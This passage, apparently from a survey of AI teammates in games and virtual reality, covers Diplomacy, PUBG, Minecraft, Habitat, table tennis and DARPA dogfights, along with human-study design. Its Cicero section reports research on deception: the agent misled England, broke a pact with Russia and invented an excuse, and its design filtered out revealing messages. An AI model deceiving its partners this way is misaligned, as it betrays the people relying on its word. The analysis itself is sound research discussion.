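To learn to write from intents, the language model needed recorded messages labeled with the writers' intentions. Players' eventual moves were a poor guide to these intentions, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on turns where players seemed to have been truthful, and used it to infer the intention behind each message. The data comprised almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the intent nor the board. Several filters then discarded messages that were nonsensical, toxic or bad for Cicero's plan.

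Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The score doesn't show how much the talking helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the score) than sending random messages from old games, and the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Copies of Cicero may need less persuading than people do, so this result probably understates the value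 of conversation in the league, but it suggests that Cicero won largely through tactics.

### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, went further and wrote publicly that Cicero would never intentionally backstab. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He says it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly, even about an attack it was planning.

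Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the published game records and came to the opposite conclusion. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After being offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

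Lewis defended Cicero by saying that it sometimes changes its mind. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Cicero made a new plan after every message, so each message to England and Germany could have matched its plan at the time, even though the whole sequence misled England. The post calls it absurd to think about deception this way, since England suffers the same harm either way. Park and colleagues reject the defence for this game because Cicero had arranged the attack with Germany before it promised England anything. That order of events makes a change of mind unlikely, but only a log of Cicero's plan at each message could rule it out.

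One feature of Cicero's design that made misleading messages more likely is a filter that estimates how each possible message would affect other players' moves. It discards messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero is about to attack England, the filter will usually discard a message that reveals the attack but keep a vague or friendly one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites this filter in classifying Cicero as functionally deceptive, while accepting that its developers were aiming for honesty.

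The other feature is Cicero's small penalty for breaking its word. To choose its final move, Cicero added each move's expected value to λ log p, where p is the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation, and λ was 0.003. Suppose that 99% of people would keep a certain promise and 1% would attack. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × log 99, or about 0.014. If a complete win counts as 1, Cicero would break the promise for an expected gain of more than about 1.4% of a win.

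Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero misled people in 24 further games, in which people filled 69 places and knew that AI was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. A program compared what players said they would do with what they did, and found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. About half of the cases it flagged were mistakes, so the comparison is rough.

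The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of other people's. But they were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. By their own account, they lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to people. (The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent.) Cicero's suggestions changed a person's planned move 10.9% of the time, about half as often as another person's did.

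On this evidence, Cicero did deceive people, and Lewis's claim that it would never intentionally backstab was too strong. Park and colleagues also exaggerated when they called it an "expert liar", because they selected striking cases and gave no rate, and the only measured rate is lower than the human rate. The girlfriend excuse was not tied to any planned move, so Cicero was probably imitating what human players write when they have been away.

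A teammate that shares the player's score has no incentive to deceive, but it can cause the same trouble as deception if it changes its plan without telling anyone. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only the current turn's moves when it wrote a message, and not how the message would affect a relationship over the game. A talking teammate needs a record of its promises so that it warns the player when a new plan breaks one.

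### PUBG Ally

In June 2026, the South Korean publisher Krafton released a public beta of a talking teammate for PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one side is left. The beta paired one person with Ella, a character that runs on a system called PUBG Ally. Most of what is known about the system's design comes from *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally*, an interview with two Krafton employees. NVIDIA, which supplied much of the software and makes the graphics cards that run it, published the interview, so it is not an independent account.

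A speech recognition program turns the player's words into text. A language model with two billion parameters, small by current standards, then chooses which observation tools to call. These tools read the game's data and return short descriptions of Ella's condition, her teammate, nearby items or the fighting. One might return that she is inside the safe zone with 24 of 30 bullets left. The model then produces words and game actions. Another program turns the words into speech, and a behaviour tree carries out the actions. The behaviour tree also handles movement, aiming and sudden combat without waiting for the model. An event in the game can start the same process, so Ella sometimes speaks first.

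All of this runs on the player's computer. Krafton tried larger models in data centres, but network delay and the models' slowness often made replies too late for a live match. The small model has to share a graphics card with a demanding game, so Krafton compressed it to fit on cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. *이제 AI 동료와 배그한다….크래프톤 펍지 엘라이* (정, 2026) gives a higher requirement, an RTX 4070 or better, and reports that Krafton is preparing a full release. The interview calls Ally fast but gives no response time.

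A model this small contains little information about PUBG, so Krafton limited the task to one map and one mode. Krafton gave a larger model a precise description of the map, the items and Ella's abilities, then trained the small model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The larger model checked the game's data again each time instead of relying on earlier readings, and the small model learned to do the same. Krafton says that, as a result, Ella's factual statements are based on data fetched moments before.

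Ally also keeps a profile of each player between matches. In playtests, one person asked for a Beryl rifle in the first match, and Ella looked for one in later matches without being reminded. More than a thousand players took part in the large playtests, but the interview includes only individual comments like this one, not overall ratings.

A reviewer for the games site PCGamesN had a much worse experience with Ella. She marked an enemy more than 200 metres away, but when the reviewer asked her to attack, she replied that there were no enemies in sight. The reviewer could see two and shot both. Later she reported a care package, a crate of valuable equipment, and then said it was gone when it was still there. As the reviewer walked up to it, an enemy in full view of Ella opened fire. She didn't warn the reviewer and spoke only to report that the reviewer was down. NoFrag's *Bêta Jusqu'au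 30 Juin De PUBG Ally, L'alliée IA Dégénérative*, a hostile French review, also criticizes Ella's slow reactions and poor advice early in the match, but acknowledges her good eyesight.

Two reviews are too few to show how often Ella fails, but the observation tools should prevent false statements about the match. The model may have answered without using a tool, or the tool's test for whether an enemy is visible may not match what the player can see. Krafton could measure Ella's accuracy by saving the game's state with each of her statements and counting how many were true when she made them.

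The missing warning may result from the slow-and-fast design. If the behaviour tree can shoot but only the language model can talk, any warning has to wait for the model and the voice, and the player may be dead by then. The behaviour tree could instead play a recorded shout as soon as it detects an enemy, and the model could add the details afterwards.

### Ubisoft's Teammates

The French publisher Ubisoft has been more open about response delays. Its experimental shooter Teammates gives the player squadmates who follow spoken orders, such as hiding behind a car and waiting for a signal before firing. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) reports on a talk that Ubisoft's staff gave at an NVIDIA conference. In early versions, the characters took more than three seconds to respond. One engineer said players don't perceive a character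 as intelligent after such a pause, even if it then does the right thing.

Ubisoft set a limit of two seconds for the whole process and says it reached 1.5. It switched to faster models for recognising speech, choosing actions and producing the voice. It also streamed the output, so the behaviour tree could start a character moving as soon as the model had produced its first complete command. The prompts that describe the scene had run to more than 10,000 tokens, and Ubisoft shortened them by 30% by removing repeated information. In the illustrative budget above, where reading the prompt takes 400 milliseconds, a cut of that size might save 120 milliseconds.

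The 1.5 seconds is the company's own figure, and the article doesn't say whether it is an average or a best case. A player would notice the slowest replies most. Ubisoft has also run the system without a data centre, using a model with four billion parameters, but the graphics cards it used, an RTX 4090 and an RTX 5090, are among the most expensive sold to consumers. Computer Weekly bases its description of the prototype on Ubisoft's presentation and includes no independent test. There is no critical reviewer's account of these squadmates, as there is of Ella.

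### Training for players of different temperaments

A fast and accurate teammate may still annoy people, because some players want constant updates and others want to be left alone. *CollabBench* (2026), by researchers at East China Normal University, Tencent and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, trains language models with simulated players who differ in this way. In one of its two games, two players search a house for items and bring them to a table. The other is Overcooked with an added action for sending a message.

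The researchers began with the Big Five, a standard way of describing personality by five traits, and had several language models play the games with different levels of each trait. They grouped similar stretches of play and had a model summarise each group as a profile of how such a player thinks and acts. One profile might describe an anxious player who hesitates and sends many messages. Another model then checked whether a player following the profile reasoned and acted consistently with it, and the researchers kept the best profiles.

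The agent they trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At every step, it writes its reasoning, a message and an action, though it sends the message only if it chooses that as its action. A whole game earns a reward for efficiency, and each step earns a further reward:

$$R_{\text{step}}=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{message}}+R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first term is 1 if the output is valid, and the second is 1 if the agent sends a message. The third is a score from 0 to 1 for whether the agent was helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, assigned by another language model that has the partner's profile. The agent plays a batch of games, and training makes its choices more likely if they came from games that went better than the batch's average. If four games take 60, 70, 80 and 90 steps, for example, the average is 75, so training makes the agent's choices in the first two games more likely and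 those in the last two less likely.

The table gives averages over the two positions the agent could play.

| Model | Steps to finish in the house (fewer is better) | Empathy in the house | Overcooked score | Helpfulness in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 87.3 | 2.4 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 67.6 | 3.2 | 100.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 65.2 | 3.2 | 136.2 | 1.8 |

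Training brought the small model almost level with a much larger one on these two measures in the house, but it stayed far behind in Overcooked, where the pace is faster. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the simulated partners and judged the agent's manner towards them. The Overcooked tests used the same scenarios as training, and the training profiles in the house were slightly altered versions of the test profiles.

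When the researchers removed the step reward from training, the agent finished faster than before training but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. The same happened when the simulated partners had no personalities. Sending a message uses up a turn, so an agent rewarded only for finishing learns to keep quiet. But rewarding every message encourages unnecessary ones, and the researchers admit that their agent's messages could still be formulaic and uninformative.

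Fifteen real people each played the house game with the untrained model, the fully trained model and one trained only for efficiency. Both trained models needed fewer steps than the untrained one. People rated the fully trained model significantly higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold. This is reasonable evidence that people prefer an agent trained to communicate. But 15 people are too few to show whether the agent treats an anxious player differently from an independent one, which was the purpose of the simulated personalities.

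### Four agents in Minecraft

The four Gemini 4 agents that defeated Minecraft's final boss in October 2026 coordinated well. Engadget reports that one ended up making the tools, another gathered food, and the agents recovered the belongings of teammates who had died. They communicated through the game's chat and a shared memory.

The agents exchanged only 229 messages in 27 hours, or about one every seven minutes, so a person playing with them would have heard very little. Much of the coordination may have gone through the shared memory, which a person could not read at a glance during a game. Across the team, an agent died about every three minutes. The agents could keep playing despite losing their belongings that often, but a person might well have left.

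All four agents also ran on the same model, so they were likely to interpret a vague message the same way and expect the same division of work. Self-play agents have this advantage in the corridor but lose it when they are paired with an unfamiliar partner. The problem also occurs outside Minecraft. Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?* describes a version of Dungeons & Dragons in which people or language models can take any role, but the results it reports compare only the models.

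A better test would replace one of the four Minecraft agents with a person and remove the shared memory. The three remaining agents would then have to tell the person what they were doing, and the person could change the plan halfway through, for example by deciding to add a tower to the base.

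## Virtual and augmented reality

In virtual reality, a headset covers the player's eyes and replaces the real surroundings with a computer-generated scene, which it redraws as the player's head moves. Augmented reality keeps the real surroundings in view and adds virtual objects, on a phone's screen or through a headset. People use "mixed reality" less consistently, but it usually means augmented reality in which the virtual objects respond to the real room, so a character can walk round a sofa and disappear behind it. "Extended reality", or XR, covers all three.

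A person who meets an agent in a virtual corridor looks, leans, or waves the agent through instead of pressing a button to go left. The agent can respond to any of these signals before the person takes a step.

### What a tracked body changes

A player in Overcooked chooses among six actions: four moves, using the object in front, and doing nothing. A headset and two hand controllers each report a position and an orientation, which makes 18 numbers per reading and 1,620 a second at 90 readings a second. (Such a stream can also identify the person.)

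Continuous motion makes behaviour cloning harder. Given a choice of buttons, a clone assigns each one a probability. With movement, the simplest clone predicts a single position f(s), and training minimises its squared distance from the position b that the person moved to:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b-f(s)\rVert^2$$

The best prediction is then the average of what people did. If half of them pass a pillar half a metre to the left and the other half pass it half a metre to the right, the clone walks into the pillar. A useful model of headset players has to represent several possible movements, for example with a random style variable like the one in GAMMA.

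An agent can use a person's gaze to predict what they are about to do. All headsets track which way the head is pointing, and some also track the eyes. In the corridor, an agent that waited one step to see which side the person took scored 0.9. If people go the way they glance with probability g, an agent that acts on the glance immediately scores g, so it should do this only if g is above 0.9. People also glance at noises, doors and the agent itself. Pointing is more deliberate, but pointing at a door could mean "go there" or "watch that".

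An agent that crowds the player is more unpleasant in a headset than on a monitor, because it appears life-size and inches from the player's face. The developer can add a penalty to the reward when the agent comes closer than, for example, a metre. But a fixed distance doesn't suit every situation, because an agent has to come close to hand something over.

The headset also limits computing time. At 90 frames a second, each frame has to be ready in about 11 milliseconds, and the agent shares that time with the physics and the drawing of a separate image for each eye. If frames arrive late, the scene lags behind the player's head movements, which can make people feel sick. The agent doesn't have to make a new decision for every frame, since the animation can continue its last one. A language model is far too slow to respond within a frame, so a character that talks also needs a fast controller.

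### From a simulated person to a real one

Developers usually begin by training the agent alongside a simulated humanoid that moves by itself. They then let a person take over the humanoid with a headset or a keyboard. The humanoid serves as a human proxy, but its body also takes up space and can block a doorway.

*Habitat 3.0*, a simulator built at Meta by Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), has furnished homes, humanoids and a virtual version of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. To make it fast enough for training, they calculated body shapes and reaching poses in advance and had the humanoids walk by repeating one recorded walking cycle. Sixteen homes, each with a robot and a humanoid, ran on a single graphics card at a combined 1,191 steps a second.

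In the first task, the robot had to find a walking humanoid and follow it at a distance of one to two metres. The robot was trained by reinforcement learning and had no map, but it found the humanoid in 97% of attempts. It also learned to back away to make room in narrow spaces. About half of its attempts still ended in a collision, as did about half of those by a hand-written program that had a map. A headset character that bumped into people this often would be unpleasant to be around. However, the humanoid was walking between random points, and a real person might have stepped around the robot more often.

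The second task was to move two objects to new places in the house. Puig and colleagues measured how much the robot helped by relative efficiency, the number of steps the person or humanoid needs alone divided by the number the pair needs together:

$$\mathrm{RE}=\frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}}$$

The researchers trained one robot with a single humanoid that was also learning, and another with three planned partners, which between them covered moving either object or both. They then tested both robots with 30 people and with ten simulated partners, about a third of which each robot had trained with.

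| Robot's practice partners | Success with practice partners | Success with the ten test partners | RE with the ten test partners | RE with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned partner | 98.5% | 50.9% | 106% | 134% |
| Three planned partners | 77.8% | 71.8% | 102% | 123% |

Each person did ten tasks alone and ten with each robot. They needed an average of 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the first robot and 1,015 with the second. Both robots clearly helped, but the difference between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

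The first robot had learned to fetch one object and leave the other to its partner. It usually failed with a simulated partner that wanted the same object. Human partners noticed which object the robot was going for and changed their plans, and they completed every task with either robot. A specialized robot can therefore be a good partner for someone flexible, even though it hasn't learned to adapt.

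Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated partners can indicate how robots will rank with people. Their two robots did rank in the same order with people as in simulation, both on relative efficiency and on how much of the work the robot did. But with only two robots, chance alone would produce the same order on any one measure half the time. The simulated difference in efficiency, 106% against 102%, was also tiny compared with the variation between training runs and partners. A developer who ranked the robots by success rate in simulation would have chosen the second one, which was no more successful with people and probably slower.

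In a further simulated test, the researchers removed the second robot's option of making small moves, such as backing up, so it no longer spent time getting out of its partner's way. With the test partners, its relative efficiency rose from 102% to 112%, but the share of tasks with a collision rose from 17% to 33%. Someone watching on a monitor might accept more collisions for greater efficiency more readily than someone in a headset. The simulator supports headsets, but the 30 participants used a keyboard and mouse, so the study can't show how close they would have let the robot come while wearing one.

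### Table tennis with a trained character

In virtual reality, a table tennis character has to respond to a player's real arm movements. Wang, Hodgins and Won (2024) built one with a complete simulated body in *Strategy and Skill Learning for Physics-based Table Tennis Animation*, whereas the opponent in the commercial headset game Eleven Table Tennis is a floating head and paddle.

The character learned in stages. It first imitated motion-capture recordings of five strokes, including the forehand drive and the backhand push. It then learned to send the ball to a chosen spot with each stroke. Switching abruptly between strokes made it miss, because one stroke often ended in the wrong position to begin the next. The researchers therefore trained a further policy to blend the chosen stroke with general table tennis movement, joint by joint. If $u^{\text{stroke}}$ and $u^{\text{general}}$ are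 the two sets of target joint angles, the character aims for

$$u=\varphi\,u^{\text{general}}+(1-\varphi)\,u^{\text{stroke}}$$

with a separate weight φ between 0 and 1 for each joint. The weights are usually lowest when the paddle meets the ball, and higher between strokes.

A strategy network chooses the next stroke and target each time the opponent hits the ball. It learns by behaviour cloning on a selection of the character's own games. To train a competitive character, the researchers kept the exchanges it won. To train a cooperative one, they kept those in which the other player managed to return the ball. If c is a shot and o is the situation, perfect cloning of the winning exchanges would change the strategy from one round to the next by

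$$\pi_{k+1}(c\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_k(c\mid o)\,\Pr(\text{win}\mid o,c)$$

Suppose the character at first uses two shots equally often, and one wins 50% of the time and the other 70%. After one round it chooses the better shot 58% of the time, and after two rounds 66%. Replacing the chance of winning with the chance of a successful return gives the cooperative version.

The human player wears a headset and holds a controller. If the simulated paddle simply jumped to wherever the hand was, it could pass through the ball. The program instead gives it the velocity needed to catch up:

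$$v=\frac{q_{\text{hand}}-q_{\text{paddle}}}{\Delta t}$$

For example, if the hand is 3 centimetres ahead of the paddle and a simulation step lasts 10 milliseconds, the paddle moves at 3 metres a second and strikes the ball with a realistic force.

People's shots differed from those of simulated opponents, so Wang and colleagues first retrained the character's strokes on games with a person. They then trained the two strategies on games with people.

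| Strategy | Points won by the character | Average hits in a rally |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with people | 64% | 4.04 |
| Competitive | 78% | 3.75 |
| Cooperative | 58% | 5.34 |

All four changes are in the intended direction, and the same method produced both a tougher opponent and a gentler one. But the researchers don't report how many people played or how many points they contested. If each percentage came from 100 points, the rise to 78% probably wouldn't be due to chance, but the fall to 58% easily could be. The researchers also don't report whether players enjoyed the longer rallies.

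This is still a clear example of a character that learned from someone in a headset. Wang and colleagues also cite a pilot study by Brenneis, Parker and colleagues (2021), in which people in virtual reality worked with agents that were still learning to make predictions.

### A fighter pilot against a learned agent

The best-known contest between a headset user and a learned agent took place in August 2020, at the AlphaDogfight Trials run by the American military research agency DARPA. Eight teams built agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*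 (2020) gives the result as 5–0 to the agent. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger flew with a headset and a joystick and never fired a shot.

Five rounds is a small sample. A pilot who won each round with probability $p$ would lose all five with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.45. But Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the tournament, also won 5–0 in the same simulator, like Heron's, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*).

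The main objection is that the agents had better information than the pilot. The simulator gave every agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, without the errors of a real sensor. The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight* contrasts this with the pilot, who had to rely on his eyes in a low-resolution headset. An F-16 is about 10 metres wide, so at 3,000 feet it spans about 0.6 degrees, or nine pixels in a headset that shows 15 pixels per degree.

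The organisers had tried to prevent this imbalance. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that they designed the headset display to match the information the agents received. It showed the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, both sides' health, and an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft. Current and former pilots helped to refine it. Banger therefore had much more information than his eyesight alone would have given him, so The Decoder's description is incomplete. But he had to read the display while flying, whereas the agent received every value precisely and at once.

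That precision mattered because an aircraft in the simulator did damage whenever its nose pointed within one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away, with more damage at closer range. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 1,500 feet a second stay in that range for 1.7 seconds, long enough for an agent to correct its aim more than 80 times. Heron's agent won largely by head-on attacks. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered an agent, calls these attacks difficult to execute and unusual for fighter pilots.

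Banger objected instead that pilots train under safety rules, such as never passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, and that these become habits. The agent had no such rules, though it did stay within the physical limits of the F-16. Banger lasted longer in each round as he abandoned the usual rules and tried to learn from how the agent flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that the agent made adjustments at a "nanosecond level". This can't be right, since the simulator accepted new actions only every 20 milliseconds, though that is still much faster than a person can react.

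The headset was another disadvantage, because fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality. Heron's own representative, quoted in Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, acknowledged that the format worked against Banger. The result is good evidence that learned agents could beat skilled pilots in this simulator, but much weaker evidence about real air combat. A fairer test would have blurred the agent's information and added a delay, like the one DeepMind used in Capture the Flag. DARPA later moved to real aircraft. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes 21 test flights, including dogfights between a human pilot and an AI-controlled F-16, but the Air Force hasn't disclosed who won.

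Lockheed's team also found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics cards, by about one part in a million. Over thousands of decisions, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team trained its agent with rounded numbers so that it would behave the same way on either card. A headset game has to run on many kinds of hardware, so a studio could test a character thoroughly and still ship one that behaves differently on some players' machines.

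### Characters in social virtual worlds

Heron's agent trained against other programs, and the headset was only Banger's display. Developers can show any existing character in a headset this way, and many talking characters in virtual reality are general-purpose language models with an added voice and body. Their conversation may be impressive, but the models learned it from text before they were used in virtual reality.

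VRChat is a social platform where people meet as avatars, with or without a headset. *ELLMA-T* (2024) reports that VRChat had more than 48,000 daily users, and that a language-model character there called Celeste AI had attracted much attention for its human-like conversation and behaviour. The paper's own VRChat character, also called ELLMA-T, is designed to give English learners situations in which to practise and personal feedback on their language. Another platform, LearningverseVR, gives its characters different personalities and backgrounds, according to the review *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025). Other headset games use language models as voice assistants that guide players through challenges.

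A virtual character run by a language model suits language practice because most of what matters is in the words. But if the model receives only a transcript, it gets no record of a learner stepping back, looking away or pointing at a cup. A developer can add a line such as "the learner is pointing at the cup", but this doesn't train the model to use that information. To train the character for headset use, the developer would have to record how people responded to its position and gestures as well as its words, and adjust the model accordingly.

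Agence is an interactive film that people can watch in a headset, released in 2020 by the studio Transitional Forms and the National Film Board of Canada. Viewers can watch small creatures living on a tiny planet or intervene. Some creatures follow scripts, while others can use policies trained by reinforcement learning. The film shows that learned characters can be used in a publicly released work. But the creatures learned to live with one another in a simulation, so an audience's enjoyment doesn't show that the creatures learned to deal with people.

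### A room that cannot be reset

An augmented reality character has to share a room that its developer has never seen. It needs cameras and depth sensors to find the floor, the furniture and the people, and it can be wrong about all of them. It can't train there by ordinary trial and error, because someone would have to reset the room after each of several hundred thousand attempts. Developers can scan a room and train the character in the copy, but the copy won't reflect later changes, such as a dog coming in or someone moving a chair.

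One of Habitat's simulated tests suggests how much worse an agent can perform when it no longer has perfect information. The robots in the table above could use a map and pick up objects instantly without ever dropping them. When Puig and colleagues replaced these abilities with learned ones in the second robot, its success rate with familiar partners fell from 78% to about 42%. They didn't retrain the part of the robot that chose what to do next, so it couldn't learn to recover from failures. Unlike Spot, an augmented reality character can't move a real cup and has to ask the person to do it.

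*XARP* (Caetano, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) provides software that lets an agent perceive and act through a headset or phone. A program on an ordinary computer sends commands to the device. The agent, usually a language model, can request the position of the user's head and hands, a camera picture or a depth image. It can then speak, display text, or place virtual objects in the room. The "eye" command returns the position of the device's camera, not the direction of the user's gaze, so an agent that treated it as gaze would misjudge where the user was looking.

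In one example, the user makes a V sign and curls a virtual dumbbell that the headset draws in their hand. After a second V sign, the agent analyses the recorded movement. It draws the path of the hand in the air, marks how far the arm should bend, and explains the main mistake aloud. The agent chooses the layout and the advice itself, using guidance it finds on the web. It is a pre-trained model with new sensory inputs, and it did not learn to coach from seeing whether people improved.

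Caetano and colleagues tested XARP mainly as a tool for developers. Twenty-four developers watched a demonstration and answered a survey, and two others used it for six weeks on a project of their own. Head and hand readings arrived at close to the headset's 72 frames a second, so an agent can get the data quickly. The tests don't show whether the agent's exercise advice is correct or whether anyone would follow it.

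XARP can deliver those readings in two ways. One keeps every reading in order, even if the program falls behind, and the other drops old readings so that the program always has the latest. A developer recording people to train an agent needs the first, because gaps would distort the movements the agent learns from. An agent interacting with someone in real time needs the second, or it may reach for where the person's hand was a moment ago.

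## Testing an agent with human partners

Developers can test a cooperative agent by pairing it with a copy of itself (self-play), agents from other training runs (cross-play), a human proxy, or real people. Each method is more expensive than the one before it, and the ranking of two agents can change from one method to the next.

Suppose one corridor agent always keeps left. A second keeps left when it first meets a partner, then copies the side that partner took at their previous meeting. Half of the agents from other training runs always keep left and half always keep right. Among people, 80% always keep left and 20% always keep right. The proxy is a clone that keeps left 80% of the time but chooses independently at each meeting. Each pair meets ten times.

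| Test | Agent that always keeps left | Agent that copies its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10 | 10 |
| Cross-play | 5 | 9.5 |
| Human proxy | 8 | 6.9 |
| People | 8 | 9.8 |

The self-play score shows only that each agent has learned the game. Cross-play shows that one of them depends on an arbitrary convention. Testing with the proxy then ranks the better agent lower, because the proxy has no lasting habits for that agent to learn.

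Cross-play results also depend on which partners the researchers choose. Simmons and colleagues trained four Lunar Lander agents, each with a different type of partner. The agent trained with slow-reacting partners came last when each agent played with new partners of the type it had trained with, but first when each played with the other three types. This was largely because slow-reacting partners were the hardest to play with, and this agent met them only in the first test.

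Researchers can check a proxy against records of human play. For its Hanabi proxies, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* measured how often a person's move was among the 10% or 20% of moves to which the proxy gave the highest probabilities. It also compared the human records with 50,000 games played between proxies, and found that two measures of playing style were nearly identical. But the corridor proxy would also pass a comparison of overall behaviour, since it keeps left exactly as often as people do.

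Rankings have also changed in real studies when agents were tested with people. In Counter Circuit, the advantage of Liang and colleagues' best agent appeared only in tests with people, and the Habitat robot that succeeded more often in simulation had no such advantage with people. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and they have designed a planned study to test this.

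### Designing the study

People improve with practice, so an agent they meet late has an advantage over one they meet early. To account for this, the planned Lunar Lander study has each of 100 participants play 20 rounds alone, then 20 with each of four types of agent in random order, then 20 more alone. A round lasts about ten seconds, so each participant plays for about 20 minutes.

Training also involves luck, so separately trained versions of the same agent can differ in quality. Suppose their quality has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a study compares one version from each of two methods, training luck alone gives the difference between them a standard deviation of √2 × 15, or about 21 points, however many people take part. With eight versions from each method, as in the 73-person study in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, that standard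 deviation falls to 7.5 points.

Simmons and colleagues will train ten versions of each agent and have ten people play with each version. They plan to separate the sources of variation with the model

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_j+u_i+v_{j,k_i}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person i's average score with agent type j, and $\beta_0$ is the average score with a reference type. The goal is to estimate $\beta_j$, the difference in average score between type j and the reference type. The other terms are $u_i$, the person's skill; $v_{j,k_i}$, the chance effect of the particular trained version; and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the remaining noise.

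The agent should also act at a human pace. Unconstrained Lunar Lander agents pressed the side thrusters more than six times as often as people did, so a high team score might reflect only the agents' speed. To match human ability, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) limited how often its agents could act in its human study.

A slow internet connection can handicap the human player. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes software for building small grid games and running them in a web browser, where people can play with agents or each other. When two people play, each browser can run its own copy of the game and predict that the other player will repeat their last action, so neither player has to wait for the other's key presses to arrive. If the prediction is wrong, the browser rewinds and replays those moments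 with the correct action.

Researchers must also decide whether to tell participants if their partner is a human or an AI, because people may cooperate differently with a partner they know to be a machine. McDonald and Gonzalez did not tell their participants. Those about to play with an agent spent 5 to 25 seconds in a simulated waiting room, as if another person might join, and a later questionnaire asked whether their partner had been a human or an AI. An ethics committee has to judge whether such concealment is acceptable. In this case the university's review board approved the study, and participants gave informed consent.

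A comparison with pairs of people shows how well players could do without the agent and whether they improve with practice. For a fair comparison, researchers should randomly assign participants to human or AI partners. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately, so they may have differed before they started playing.

Paying participants by results gives them a reason to try. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), participants earned 10 cents a point, and these bonuses made up about three quarters of their pay. McDonald and Gonzalez paid 3 cents a dish, up to $1.50. Anyone credited with three dishes a game would have reached that limit in the 17th of the 20 games and had no financial reason to keep cooking.

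Finally, researchers should set their rules for excluding people before they see the scores. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* collected data from 119 people and removed those who were inactive or failed questions designed to catch careless answers. Its reported statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings. Such rules can exclude people who clicked at random, but also people who gave up because the agent was annoying.

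### How many people to recruit

Suppose that each person plays with two agents, and the developer wants to detect a mean difference of δ = 10 points. The difference between a person's two scores varies across people with a standard deviation σ of 30. The number of people needed is about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=7.84\times\left(\frac{30}{10}\right)^2\approx 71$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

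The study would have to be much larger if each person played with only one agent, because differences in skill between people would no longer cancel out. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 50, the developer would need 2 × 7.84 × (50/10)² = 392 people for each agent, or 784 in all.

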